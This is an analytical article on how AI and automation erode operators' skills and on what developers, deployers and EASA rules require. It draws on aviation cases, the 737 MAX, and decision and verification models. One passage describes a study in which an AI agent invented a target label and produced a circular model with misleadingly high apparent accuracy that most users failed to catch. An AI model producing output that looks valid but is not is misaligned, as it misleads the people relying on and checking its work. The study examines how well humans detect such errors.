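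Experiments that measure performance while an AI system is working don't show what happens when it fails. They can still make paying for an operator's practice seem wasteful, because a person sometimes makes a better machine's results worse. In an experiment by Goh and colleagues, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The experiments in the meta-analysis also tested working systems, but most used simpler ones that predate today's language models, so the machine probably outperforms the person more often now.

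Research on earlier tools is also somewhat reassuring. Two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' problem-solving. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong and the pupil still decides which sum to do.

Practice can also lower output and cause accidents. In the mathematical model of a firm's choices in *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), a worker produces less on a day spent doing a task that AI does better. Helicopter pilots must rehearse autorotation, a descent without engine power, but the rehearsal itself sometimes ends in an accident, according to Aviation Week's *Conditions That Cause Autorotation Mishaps*.

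### A skill that pilots stopped learning

In 1949, US regulators stopped requiring trainee private pilots to practise spins, in which a stalled aircraft rotates as it falls. More pilots were dying in practice spins than in accidental ones, according to *To spin or not to spin*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. Instructors instead taught trainees to recognise a stall early, and regulators hoped that manufacturers would build aircraft that were harder to spin.

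Stalls and spins accounted for 48% of accidents in the late 1940s, about 25% in the late 1960s and about 14% between 1993 and 2001, according to AOPA's *The spin training debate rages on 65 years later*. The decline doesn't prove that dropping spin training made flying safer, because aircraft designs also improved and investigators changed how they classified accidents. It is also unclear whether the 48% refers to all accidents, as AOPA says, or only to fatal ones, as an official quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *The Spin Debate* says.

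A better argument for the decision is that most of these accidents happened too close to the ground for even perfect technique to work in time. In 1980 an official of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Congress that only 7% of them began high enough for a proficient pilot to recover fully.

Thirteen of the 16 witnesses at the 1980 hearing wanted spin training back, and some pilots say that a trained pilot can stop a spin in its first quarter-turn. The FAA still refused to require it, but kept it for flight instructors, so they could still teach the skill to anyone who wanted it.

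### The case for keeping a skill

The usual reason for keeping a skill is that the operator must take over when the system fails. Bainbridge makes this argument, and AccComp's accountants showed what can happen when operators can no longer do the work. Another reason is that people may be unable to judge work they could not have done themselves. If that is true, this second reason matters more, because operators check output every day and take over only occasionally.

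People can check work they could not do themselves when they have evidence that does not depend on being able to do it. Anyone who knows the rules can check a finished sudoku, even if they could never solve it, and someone who cannot program can see that a web page fails to load. A doctor reading a list of possible diagnoses has no such evidence until the test results come back, so she has to rely on her own knowledge of medicine.

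Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, tested whether doing a task makes people better at monitoring it. Eighteen students either steered a cursor to follow a moving target or watched a simulated autopilot do it. Occasionally the cursor began responding differently to the controls, and the students had to pull a trigger when they noticed. After three days, some of those who had been steering switched to monitoring. They detected the changes better than students who started monitoring without having steered first. A group that had already monitored for three days did no better than those beginners.

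The students learned something from steering that they did not learn from watching. But the experiment was small and tested hand control, so the result may not apply to diagnosis or programming.

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews other experiments on noticing failures and finds that they conflict. In one, people caught 70% of engine malfunctions when they ran the task by hand and under 40% when automation ran it. In Ephrath and Curry's experiment, professional pilots missed failures only in the part of the flying they did by hand. A possible explanation is that controlling a system gives people extra clues but uses up attention. Both experiments test the effect of what people are doing when a failure occurs, so they don't contradict Kessel and Wickens's finding about what people had learned earlier.

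In a more recent study of office work, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals half an hour and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions made clear that the data did not record who had left. When no one intervened, the agent invented a "leaver" label from some of the data and then predicted the label from the same data, so the model's apparent accuracy of over 90% did not measure how well it could predict who would leave.

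Eleven of the 15 people who produced a trained model made this kind of mistake. Two of the experts noticed that their model was circular, but none of the novices did. When asked to explain their own work, experts scored 51% on average and novices scored 22%. Yet three of the eight experts scored zero, and the experts who understood little had mostly left the work to the agent. One handed everything to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

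The sample is small and participants rated their own expertise, but the pattern is plausible. Knowing how to do the task helped people notice a subtle error if they checked. Checking took time, and the people who understood their work best finished less than half as much of it as the others.

Even experts who check an AI's output miss many of its errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They detected 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

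Operators need to be able to do a task themselves if a wrong answer can look right and nothing else will expose it in time. If a test, a measurement or a second system would reliably reveal the error, they may not need that ability.

### A decision rule

A simple rule compares the value of a practised fallback with the cost of practice. Keep a skill if:

p × (q1 − q0) × L > c

Here p is the chance that the operator must act alone in a given operation. The chance of success is q1 with a practised skill and q0 with a faded one. L is the loss from a failure, and c is the cost of practice per operation.

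Suppose a wrong diagnosis of chest pain costs €200,000 on average, including a monetary value for the harm to the patient, and keeping doctors' skills in practice costs €20 per patient. These numbers are invented.

| Chance that the doctor must work alone (p) | Success if practised (q1) | Success if out of practice (q0) | Value of practice per patient | Worth €20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 90% | 75% | €150 | Yes |
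| 1 in 2,000 | 90% | 75% | €15 | No |
| 1 in 2,000 | 90% | 60% | €30 | Yes |
| 1 in 20,000 | 90% | 60% | €3 | No |

As the model becomes more reliable, p falls and the skill is worth less. With q0 at 75%, practice breaks even when p is 1 patient in 1,500. But a more reliable model also gives doctors less accidental practice, so their unpractised skill may fade further, which is why the answer changes back in the third row. This fading can only delay the point where practice stops being worth its cost. At 1 patient in 20,000, practice would be worth just €9 even if an unpractised doctor always failed.

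Singh and colleagues distinguish an AI system's reliability, which is how often it works, from its capability, which is how good its output is when it does. Better output doesn't make the system work more often, but it increases what is lost when people practise without it, because a patient whom a doctor diagnoses alone misses out on a better diagnosis. Their model suggests that a firm that wants workers' skills only as a fallback should give most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to gain. If workers can leave for jobs that teach them more, the firm may favour its most skilled workers instead.

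The rule fits the spin decision quite well. Near the ground, q1 was hardly higher than q0, and c included the deaths of trainees. Hand-flying an airliner at high altitude is the opposite case, because L is hundreds of lives and pilots can practise safely in a simulator.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers only the patients the doctor sees without the model, but she also checks the model's list for all the others. Suppose the model is wrong for 1 patient in 50, and that a practised doctor corrects 60% of its errors while an unpractised one corrects 40%. Practice is then worth 0.02 × 0.20 × €200,000 = €800 per patient, forty times its cost. Better checking alone would pay for the practice unless the model's error rate fell below 1 in 2,000.

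But a confident doctor may also overrule the model when it is right. If practice led doctors to replace one more correct diagnosis in every 200 with a wrong one, the extra harm would be about €980 per patient, enough to eliminate the gain. This could be how people worsened the results of the stronger AI systems in Vaccaro's meta-analysis. A hospital therefore has to measure both the errors its doctors catch and the ones they introduce.

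The rule also treats each failure as separate. If one hospital's model goes down, ambulances can go elsewhere, unless every hospital in the region uses the same model. Sharing a model may leave the average p unchanged but make L much larger.

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a protocol for bringing such risks into the decision to automate. Developed at Santander bank's AI lab, it scores a job from 0 to 1 on four risks that ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits: loss of unwritten knowledge, weaker resilience, future regulation and lost public trust. A score of 0.70 or more on either of the first two means that people should keep doing the job. The score for weaker resilience rises when several automated systems depend on each other and nobody can do the work by hand.

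The scores are less objective than they look, because the lab set the weights by internal consensus. In one example, a loan-approval job with no manual fallback and three dependent systems scores only about 0.61 for resilience and passes. The protocol also gives a warning when automation does at least 80% of a process, measured by working time, but cancels the warning if a regulator requires human oversight at any step. That exception is hard to justify, since people can meet a legal duty to be present without practising the skills they would need to do the work.

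Finally, nobody knows p exactly. Suppose the hospital thinks that 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely. If q0 is 75%, practice is worth about €83 per patient on average, so the hospital should keep the skill, even though it should not if p were known to be 1 in 2,000. Showing that p is low takes a long time, because to be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 1,500, the hospital would need about 4,500 patients in a row without a failure, and more if failures come in clusters. Keeping a skill unnecessarily is also easier to fix than losing one that is needed, because a hospital can stop practice at any time but may need years to rebuild a skill.

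### Maintaining the capacity to check

Gan and Gan study how much checking skill an organisation should keep in reserve. They define verification capacity as people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the automated checker. Their example is a software team that reviews changes with an analysis tool that is sometimes unavailable.

In their model, evidence about a possible error comes from basic tests that need no special skill, from human expertise and from the checker. Expertise fades by 15% per period unless practice or training replaces it. The organisation chooses how much of each to pay for, so as to minimise the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors. Gan and Gan then compare three checkers of different quality:

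| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with checker | Detected when it first fails | Detected 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the model, the organisation with the best checker catches the fewest errors during an outage. When the checker is good, more human skill would prevent few additional errors, so it isn't worth paying for. This happens even though nobody in the model is complacent and the organisation bears the full cost of its mistakes. Over the long run, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker, compared with 15.0% with the worst. During outages, it misses 41.3% with the best, compared with 23.0% with the worst.

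An organisation that finds this unacceptable can set a minimum detection rate for outages without knowing p. Requiring people to detect at least half of all errors without the checker adds about 15% to costs with the best checker. It adds nothing with the other two, because organisations using them already have enough skill to meet the requirement.

Gan and Gan translate such a target into a required level of skill using d′, a standard measure of how well someone distinguishes errors from sound work:

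d′ = z(share of errors detected) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Detecting 90% of errors while wrongly flagging 5% of sound work requires a d′ of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.93. Capability is d′ squared minus 0.25, the value for people without special training. This target therefore requires 8.31 units of capability, about 3.4 times what the organisation with the intermediate checker has.

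Retraining people after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. Suppose a team needs one unit of skill, loses 10% of its skill each period, and new training takes four periods to help. If the team starts with exactly one unit, it will have 0.73 by the fourth decision. To still have one unit then, it has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. Long outages make this worse, because the incentive to train is weak while the checker works and rises sharply once it has failed.

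Instead of keeping people in practice, the organisation could use a second checker, postpone decisions or accept more false alarms, which may be cheaper. With the best checker, letting reviewers wrongly flag 20% of sound work during an outage, instead of 5%, raises detection at the start from 21.5% to 50.6%.

The percentages come from invented parameters, so they illustrate a mechanism and do not predict what will happen in a real team. The mechanism assumes that the checker substitutes for human skill. Some tools make expertise more valuable, and if the checker is one of them, improving it could be a reason to keep more expertise. The model also assumes that people know when the checker has failed. Some failures are silent, so Gan and Gan recommend regularly testing both the checker and the people.

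Some industries already require a minimum amount of practice. A licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. Gan and Gan would instead base the minimum on how many errors people can detect unaided.

### The new skills

Operators also need skills that the job did not require before AI. Cramet (2025), in *Fly AI like a “Sully”*, a presentation on air traffic control, lists several for controllers and technicians, including understanding an AI system's limits, validating its decisions, handling its errors and staying vigilant when it is faulty. Most such lists come down to four skills:

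| Skill | What the operator must be able to do | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the system's limits | Say which cases it handles badly and what it is set to do now | Asiana 214's crew did not realise that the autothrottle would not correct their speed |
| Calibrating trust | Rely on the system as much as its record justifies, and no more | Radiologists follow wrong suggestions |
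| Detecting failure | Notice a wrong answer that looks right | Novices accept a circular model |
| Taking over | Work out the situation quickly and act without the system | Air France 447's copilots never recognised the stall |

Operators can trust AI too much or too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI system gave them wrong answers. In another study, radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions. Operators' confidence is also a poor guide to the quality of their work. In the study by Ma and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were much more confident in their work, but it was no better than other people's.

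An operator can learn a system's limits from its developer, and learn how much to trust it by seeing where it has been right and wrong. Detecting failures and taking over depend much more on the old skills of doing the task without the system, so a course on the AI system cannot replace practice at the task. A training needs analysis can identify which skills a particular job needs by comparing what the job requires with what the people who do it can do.

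### What the pilots' associations want

In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European pilots' association ECA and the international federation IFALPA want AI only to support pilots. It should present options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and how confident it is. Pilots should choose an option or reject them all, start any action themselves, and be able to override any automation that uses AI. These conditions would allow Level 1 AI on EASA's scale and perhaps some of Level 2A, but not a virtual co-pilot that makes its own decisions.

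The associations also say that trust in AI should come from certification, understanding and training rather than branding, and that pilots should challenge the system's output where necessary. They want training in how to work with AI, and in critical thinking, intuition and making decisions under stress.

These organisations represent pilots, who have an interest in keeping their authority and their jobs, but they make a good argument that people held responsible for a decision need real control over it. However, authority alone does not preserve skill, because a pilot who always chooses from the system's options gets no practice at thinking of options. The right to override is useful only if the pilot can tell when to use it and what to do next.

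## What training duties begin while the system is being designed?

Developers decide what skills operators will need long before anyone trains them. To get a safety-critical system approved, a developer estimates how often each part might fail and how bad the result would be. In many of those estimates, the developer assumes that a person will notice the failure and deal with it. If operators lack the skill to do this, the system is more dangerous than its approval suggests, even though every component works as designed.

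European air traffic law defines a "functional system" as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment, as EASA notes in its 2024 guidance. On that definition, a controller's loss of the ability to keep aircraft apart unaided is a weakness in the system, just as a faulty radar is.

### Minimum training for each aircraft type

In aviation, some training requirements are already set during design. Airline pilots need a separate qualification, called a type rating, for each type of airliner they fly, and regulators work out the minimum training for it while the manufacturer seeks approval for the aircraft. In the United States, an FAA panel called a Flight Standardization Board evaluates the aircraft and the proposed training, then publishes its requirements. In the EU, the manufacturer draws up a minimum syllabus, which EASA approves as part of the aircraft's "operational suitability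 data". Airlines can add to the minimum but can't go below it.

If the aircraft is a new version of an older one, its pilots may need to learn only the differences. The FAA has five levels of training for this:

| Training level | How pilots learn the differences |
|---|---|
| A | Reading on their own, such as a revised page of the manual |
| B | Aided instruction, such as a computer-based course |
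| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular systems |
| D | Practice of flight manoeuvres on a more capable device |
| E | Training in a full flight simulator or the aircraft, usually for a new type rating |

An airline pays for simulator time and loses the pilot's working hours during training, so an aircraft that needs only level B training is easier to sell. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep a new version similar to the old one, which can make flying safer because pilots' habits still work. It also gives them a reason to play down the differences that remain.

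### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 and wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than Level B training. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots had to train in a simulator, according to a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives committee that investigated the aircraft.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made the nose rise more readily in some manoeuvres close to a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and a false reading from that sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

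Boeing needed MCAS mainly to give the controls the feel that certification rules require, but its wish to avoid simulator training affected how it described the software. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and more training, and proposed describing it to outsiders as part of an existing system. The wish to avoid training may also have affected the design. A Boeing engineer later alleged that managers had rejected a backup for detecting false airspeed readings partly because pilots might need training on it.

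In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who set the training knew of a version that acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. By then Boeing was extending MCAS to low speeds and letting it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA chose training level B, and its published training requirements did not mention MCAS.

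Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and respond within about four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing tested pilots' responses by simulating the movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In a real flight, that failure would also set off other alarms.

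On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed all 189 people aboard. Boeing and the FAA then told pilots to respond to such a failure by cutting power to the motor that moves the tail. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew did so, but their aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died. Knowing which switches to use was not enough, and simulator practice could have shown pilots how stiff the wheel becomes at high speed. But the simulator had to reproduce those forces, and Boeing's software at the time did not do so accurately.

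Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud. Software that powerful should never have depended on one sensor, so better training would not have made the original design acceptable. Boeing redesigned the software, and the FAA required simulator training before pilots could fly the MAX again.

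Boeing had given pilots a new task that nobody had taught them, so this was a failure of skilling, not a case of either crew losing a skill. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI, but the developer of an AI system has the same conflict of interest that Boeing had, because it tells the regulator what operators will have to learn and makes more money if it lists less.

### EASA's objectives for AI systems

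EASA's 2024 guidance sets objectives for developers of AI systems and suggests "means of compliance", which are ways to show that a developer has met them. Four of the objectives concern what operators can do:

| Objective | What the developer should do | Suggested means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| CO-01 | List the operators, their roles and responsibilities, and the training, qualifications and skills it assumes they have | None of its own |
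| ET-02 | Ensure that the system carries no risk of creating over-reliance | Test that operators can still oversee it |
| ET-07 | Identify the new skills operators need and close any training gaps | Compare past working practice with what the system will require, then provide theoretical and practical training, followed by mentoring on the job |
| ET-08 | Assess the risk of de-skilling and reduce it through a training needs analysis and training | Provide practice in a controlled environment and test skills at the end, with stricter measures at Level 2B than at Level 2A |

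CO-01 is useful only if the developer writes down something that others can check. "Controllers who can resolve a conflict between two aircraft unaided within a minute" is more useful to a regulator than "qualified air traffic controllers", because somebody can test that assumption now and again in five years. The list also feeds into a description of how people will use the system. EASA says this description should cover situations in which the system performs badly, and it asks developers to involve operators' representatives from planning through to approval.

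ET-02 is very strict as written. A developer could hardly promise "no risk" of over-reliance, because people are tempted to stop checking any reliable tool. The suggested test is more practical, but a developer runs it before approval, with people who learned the job without the system. AccComp's accountants would probably have passed it in 2008, before they had forgotten the work. The test can therefore detect a system that is impossible to oversee from the start, but not one that erodes its operators' skills over several years.

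ET-08 deals with that slower change. EASA does not explain why it wants stricter measures at Level 2B, but a good reason follows from its definitions. At Level 2A, the developer decides in advance which tasks the AI system does at each stage. At Level 2B, the division of work changes during use, so nobody can be sure beforehand which skills the operator will still get to practise.

EASA's objective is to keep operators' skills at an "adequate proficiency level", but it sets no pass mark and no interval for retesting. The developer can design a course but cannot make operators attend, because it doesn't employ them. This is presumably why EASA links both ET-07 and ET-08 to its provisions for organisations.

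A larger gap is that neither ET-07 nor ET-08 covers never-skilling, in which beginners never learn the old skills. ET-07 covers skills that the AI system makes necessary, and ET-08 covers skills that people already have and might lose. A developer could therefore meet both objectives in full while the next generation goes without the old skills.

These objectives are guidance rather than law, but EASA can refer to them when it sets conditions for approving a particular product. A developer that ignores them therefore takes a risk.

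### A training needs analysis for air traffic control

Suppose a developer is designing a tool for controllers who direct aircraft at cruising height. Software already warns them when two aircraft are on course to pass too close. The new tool proposes a way to resolve the conflict, such as turning one aircraft 15 degrees left, and the controller accepts, changes or rejects it. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes this as one of two likely ways of using AI agents in control rooms. In the other, the agent controls the traffic and a person supervises. The new tool would be at Level 1B on EASA's scale. The numbers below are invented.

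The analysis starts with the operators and what the safety assessment assumes about them. The operators are qualified controllers, trainees and the supervisors who decide when to switch the tool off. Suppose the tool proposes something unsafe in 1 conflict out of 2,000, and the safety target allows one unsafe instruction from this cause in 40,000 conflicts. Controllers must then catch at least 19 in 20 of the unsafe proposals. They must also be able to keep aircraft apart without the tool if it fails.

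Next, the developer compares the job before and after:

| Task | Before | After | Effect on skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the conflict | Controller, with a software warning | Same | Little change |
| Devise a solution | Controller | Tool, with the controller making changes | Much less practice |
| Check the solution against other traffic | Controller, while devising it | Controller, after reading the proposal | Harder, because somebody else's plan needs checking |
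| Instruct the pilots | Controller, by radio | Same | No change |
| Recognise that the tool is wrong or has failed | Not needed | Controller | New skill |

An air traffic controller used to solve 40 conflicts between aircraft in a shift. In trials of a prototype that proposes solutions, controllers accept 36 out of 40 unchanged, so they get a tenth of their former practice at devising their own. They may also lose some of their mental picture of the traffic, which they used to build up while looking for a solution. Devising solutions and keeping that picture are both reasoning skills, the kind that faded most in airline pilots. Trainees who have the tool from the start may never acquire them.

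The developer then plans training for each gap. To learn the new skills, controllers take a one-day course on situations the tool handles badly, such as storms it has no data about. They do simulator exercises in which some proposals are deliberately unsafe, and then work ten shifts with a mentor. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* suggests maintaining the old skills through rotating roles and continued hands-on controlling. Under the developer's plan, controllers work one quiet hour of each shift with the tool off, and handle heavy traffic in a simulator every three months. Trainees must qualify without the tool before they may use it.

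Testing has to begin before the tool arrives. Every controller does a simulator run without it, which provides a baseline that the control centre can't get later. The centre should also find a comparison group at a centre that isn't getting the tool.

After that, each controller takes two tests every three months. In the first, the tool stops working during a busy period. To pass, the controller has to resolve every conflict at least two minutes before the aircraft would come too close. In the second, the controller reviews 50 proposals, five of them unsafe, and has to catch at least four of the five.

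A controller who catches 95% of unsafe proposals will pass the second test about 98% of the time. But one who catches only 60% will still pass about a third of the time, so one test is weak evidence about one person. Four tests in a year give much better evidence, because the weaker controller has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. The centre can also combine the results of its 60 controllers, who together see 300 unsafe proposals in each round. If they miss no more than eight in total, the centre can be 95% confident that its controllers miss fewer than 1 in 20 on average.

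Even this result is probably too favourable, because one proposal in ten is unsafe in the test, compared with one in 2,000 at work, and people look harder when they expect to find something. The test measures what controllers can do when alert, so the centre also needs to review how they treat real proposals.

If controllers catch only 85% of unsafe proposals in early trials, an unsafe instruction would get through in about 1 in 13,000 conflicts, three times what the target allows. The developer could try more training, make the tool more reliable so that only 1 proposal in 6,000 is unsafe, or stop the tool from making proposals in the situations it handles worst. Doing the analysis during design keeps all these options open. Once the tool is in every control room, extra training is likely to be the cheapest response, whether or not it is the best one.

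Training may also not solve the problem. According to *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control*, AI agents would probably help controllers handle growing volumes of traffic. If a control centre lets a fifth more aircraft into each sector because an AI tool makes this manageable, even a controller in perfect practice may be unable to cope when the tool fails. The developer would then have to provide another fallback, such as a second tool or a way to reduce traffic quickly.

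### What aviation professionals think

EASA asked aviation professionals for their views on AI before it drafted binding rules. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports on the survey, which covered eight hypothetical uses or effects of AI, including the risk of de-skilling. Respondents said how comfortable they felt with each scenario, how much they trusted it and whether they would accept it. Two-thirds of them rejected at least one scenario.

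The 231 respondents gave an average rating of 4.4 out of 7 across all the scenarios, according to slides by David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia (Waller, *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*). In the de-skilling scenario, 89.2% wanted regulation, but respondents wanted regulation of nearly everything, and 80.5% wanted it even for software that assigns airlines to airport terminals. Their choice of supervisor is more revealing, since 76.5% chose EASA for de-skilling, the highest figure among the six scenarios for which Waller gives results. The others ranged from 51.8% to 68.0%.

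These answers are opinions and don't measure lost skill. Most respondents had more than ten years' experience, and about a fifth worked for national aviation authorities, which may make them friendlier to regulation than their colleagues. Respondents also wanted people to keep up manual practice and a sound process for assessing competence, both close to what EASA had already written in ET-08.

### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

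EASA published its first draft rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU AI Act. Under its plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the agency would base the rules on its 2024 guidance, so one would expect the four objectives to reappear.

In his slides on ethics, however, Waller lists three specific requirements for the new ethics assessment, and none mentions de-skilling, new skills or over-reliance. Developers would have to avoid unfair bias. For Level 2 systems, they would also have to avoid emotional attachment, addiction and manipulation, and anything "socially unacceptable" in how people use the system. The 2024 version of ET-02 did include over-reliance alongside attachment, addiction and manipulation.

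EASA probably moved these subjects rather than dropping them. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, another set of slides, goes through the 2024 ethics objectives and notes that over-reliance has been "pushed to HF4AI", the human factors requirements. The same slide includes the competency gap (ET-07) and the risk of de-skilling (ET-08), and a second note with almost the same wording most likely refers to them. The slide still lists a provision for organisations to adapt their training to AI.

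There is a good case for moving de-skilling from ethics to human factors. EASA put it under ethics because it took its headings from an EU checklist for trustworthy AI, which treats effects on work and skills as part of social well-being. This is closer to Braverman's concern for the worker than to Bainbridge's concern for the plant. Under human factors, de-skilling would sit next to the requirements on errors and failures, and the question would be whether the operator can still do what the safety assessment assumes.

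But the duty may not survive under its new heading. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that explainable AI and human-centred design should ensure that operators understand the system's limits and can step in safely. A developer could achieve that on the system's first day in use without considering which skills operators will have lost three years later. Neither EASA's summary of the draft rules nor its June 2026 announcement of the proposed third issue of its guidance mentions de-skilling. The duty will survive only if the final human-factors rules still require developers to assess the loss of existing skills and plan practice to prevent it.

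The third issue may also change how much work a developer has to do. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of its opening chapters, explains that every developer must complete the whole first part of the assessment, including the ethics part. How deeply a developer must work on human-centred design depends on how critical the system is and on its AI Level. If de-skilling now falls under human-centred design, the developer of a tool that seems harmless may have to do less about it.

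Another proposal in the third issue would let EASA lower the level of assurance it requires by one step, within limits, if an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall. This could reward developers for ignoring lost skill, because they could count every error the system prevents and leave out the ones that out-of-practice operators make when it fails. An accurate calculation of the benefit has to include how operators will perform without the system after years of using it.

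Under EASA's draft rules, a certified system could not keep learning while in use, and developers would have to introduce updates through a controlled process. This would make training easier to plan, because operators could train on the version they use at work. Each update would also be a natural time to repeat the training needs analysis.

EASA's rules are still drafts. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency still had to respond to them, as Ryan reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

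The first systems to reach operators will probably be at Level 1. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. ET-08 requires developers to do more about de-skilling as the AI Level rises, so these early systems would face the lightest requirements, even though a low AI Level does not mean a low risk to skills. The AI projects EASA showcased in September 2026 included a cockpit assistant that helps crews organise information and compare options. Its developer emphasises that the pilot remains the decision-maker, which would probably put it at Level 1B.

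## What training duties continue once the system is in service?

A developer can test operators before the AI system is approved, but those operators learned the job without it. Only the deployer can find out whether they and their replacements can still do the job five years later, because the deployer employs them and plans their working day.

In aviation, deployers already have a process that could address fading skill. International standards require airlines and air traffic control providers to run a safety management system, and Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, note that the requirement now extends to aircraft design and manufacturing. But each organisation largely decides which hazards to include, so fading skill gets attention only if someone records it as a hazard.

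### An entry in the risk register

A risk register lists an organisation's hazards, the measures it takes against each one, and the person responsible. The air traffic control centre in the previous section, where 60 controllers use a tool that proposes ways to keep aircraft apart, could make the following entry (the numbers are invented).

| Part of the entry | What the centre writes |
|---|---|
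| Hazard | Controllers can no longer resolve conflicts in time when the tool fails |
| Cause | The tool now devises nine solutions out of ten |
| Possible result | Two aircraft pass too close during an outage |
| Measures | One hour per shift without the tool, and heavy traffic in a simulator every three months |
| Indicator | Number of controllers who fail the three-monthly outage test |
| Baseline | 3 of 60, before the tool arrived |
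| Threshold for more training | 7 of 60 |
| Threshold for limiting traffic | 12 of 60 |
| Person responsible | Head of operations |

The threshold is seven because some controllers will fail by chance. If every controller still has a 95% chance of passing, seven or more will fail in about 3% of test rounds. If the real pass rate has dropped to 85%, seven or more will fail in about 82% of rounds, so the centre will probably notice within three months and almost certainly within six. A threshold of five would catch a decline sooner but would raise a false alarm in about 18% of rounds.

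If eight controllers fail the test a year after the tool arrives, each practises with an instructor and works under supervision until they pass a retest. The head of operations also has to find out why they failed. If most of the eight trained after the tool arrived, they may never have learned to devise solutions, and they need the course that older colleagues took. If they are veterans, the practice hour is probably too short or too quiet. If controllers at a centre without the tool have also got worse, the test may have become harder.

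The centre then makes a change, such as doubling the practice time, and watches the next few rounds. A fall from eight failures to five could be luck. If failures reach 12, training isn't working quickly enough, and the centre has to let fewer aircraft into each sector until it does.

An indicator that is much easier to collect would use data the tool already records. Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry (2026), in *The Role of Safety Management Systems (SMS)*, suggest watching for trends in how often people override an AI system and how often the two disagree. These trends are hard to interpret. If controllers used to change four proposals in 40 and now change two, the tool may have improved or the controllers may have stopped checking it. The centre can use override rates to decide when to look more closely, but it still has to test people with the tool off.

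### EASA's provisions for organisations

EASA's 2024 guidance contains objectives for developers and eight provisions for the organisations that develop or use AI systems. Four of these provisions relate to operators' skills.

ORG-03 calls for a continuous safety assessment, in which the organisation collects data from daily operation, looks for trends that could erode safety margins and corrects what it finds. The developer prepares for this during design by deciding what to record and by setting target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that its design assumptions still hold. EASA does not suggest any values. Since the developer has to state what skills it assumes operators have, a limit such as seven failures in 60 would be a suitable threshold.

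EASA bases the assessment on operational data and in-service events, but a skill that nobody uses produces neither. AccComp's tax reports were almost perfect for seven years while its accountants forgot how to prepare them. A deployer that fully follows ORG-03 could have excellent data on its AI system and still not learn that its operators had lost their skills until the first long outage.

Under ORG-04, the organisation keeps reassessing the system's ethical aspects through an AI ethics review board. In the 2024 guidance, these aspects include new skills (ET-07) and de-skilling (ET-08), so the board should in principle ask every year or so whether operators are losing skill. If EASA moves both subjects to human factors, as its slides suggest, ORG-04 may no longer cover them.

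Under ORG-07, organisations should adapt their training to AI by identifying the competencies people need to deal with the system and changing the syllabus accordingly. That wording covers new skills better than old ones, so an airline could satisfy it with a good course on the AI system and no practice in working without it.

Under ORG-08, organisations using AI systems should ensure that operators' licences and certificates take account of AI. They can't do this alone, because national authorities issue the licences. For air traffic controllers, the obvious place to add this is the unit endorsement, the part of the licence that allows them to work at a particular centre. Controllers must renew it periodically, and an authority could require them to pass a test with the AI tool off each time.

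EASA also wants awareness training for everyone from designers to top management, and for instructors, examiners, regulators and inspectors. The topics include the basic concepts of AI, the AI Levels, human factors and safety management. Managers need it because they decide whether staff get time to practise. Examiners and inspectors need it because the quality of a test depends on the person marking it.

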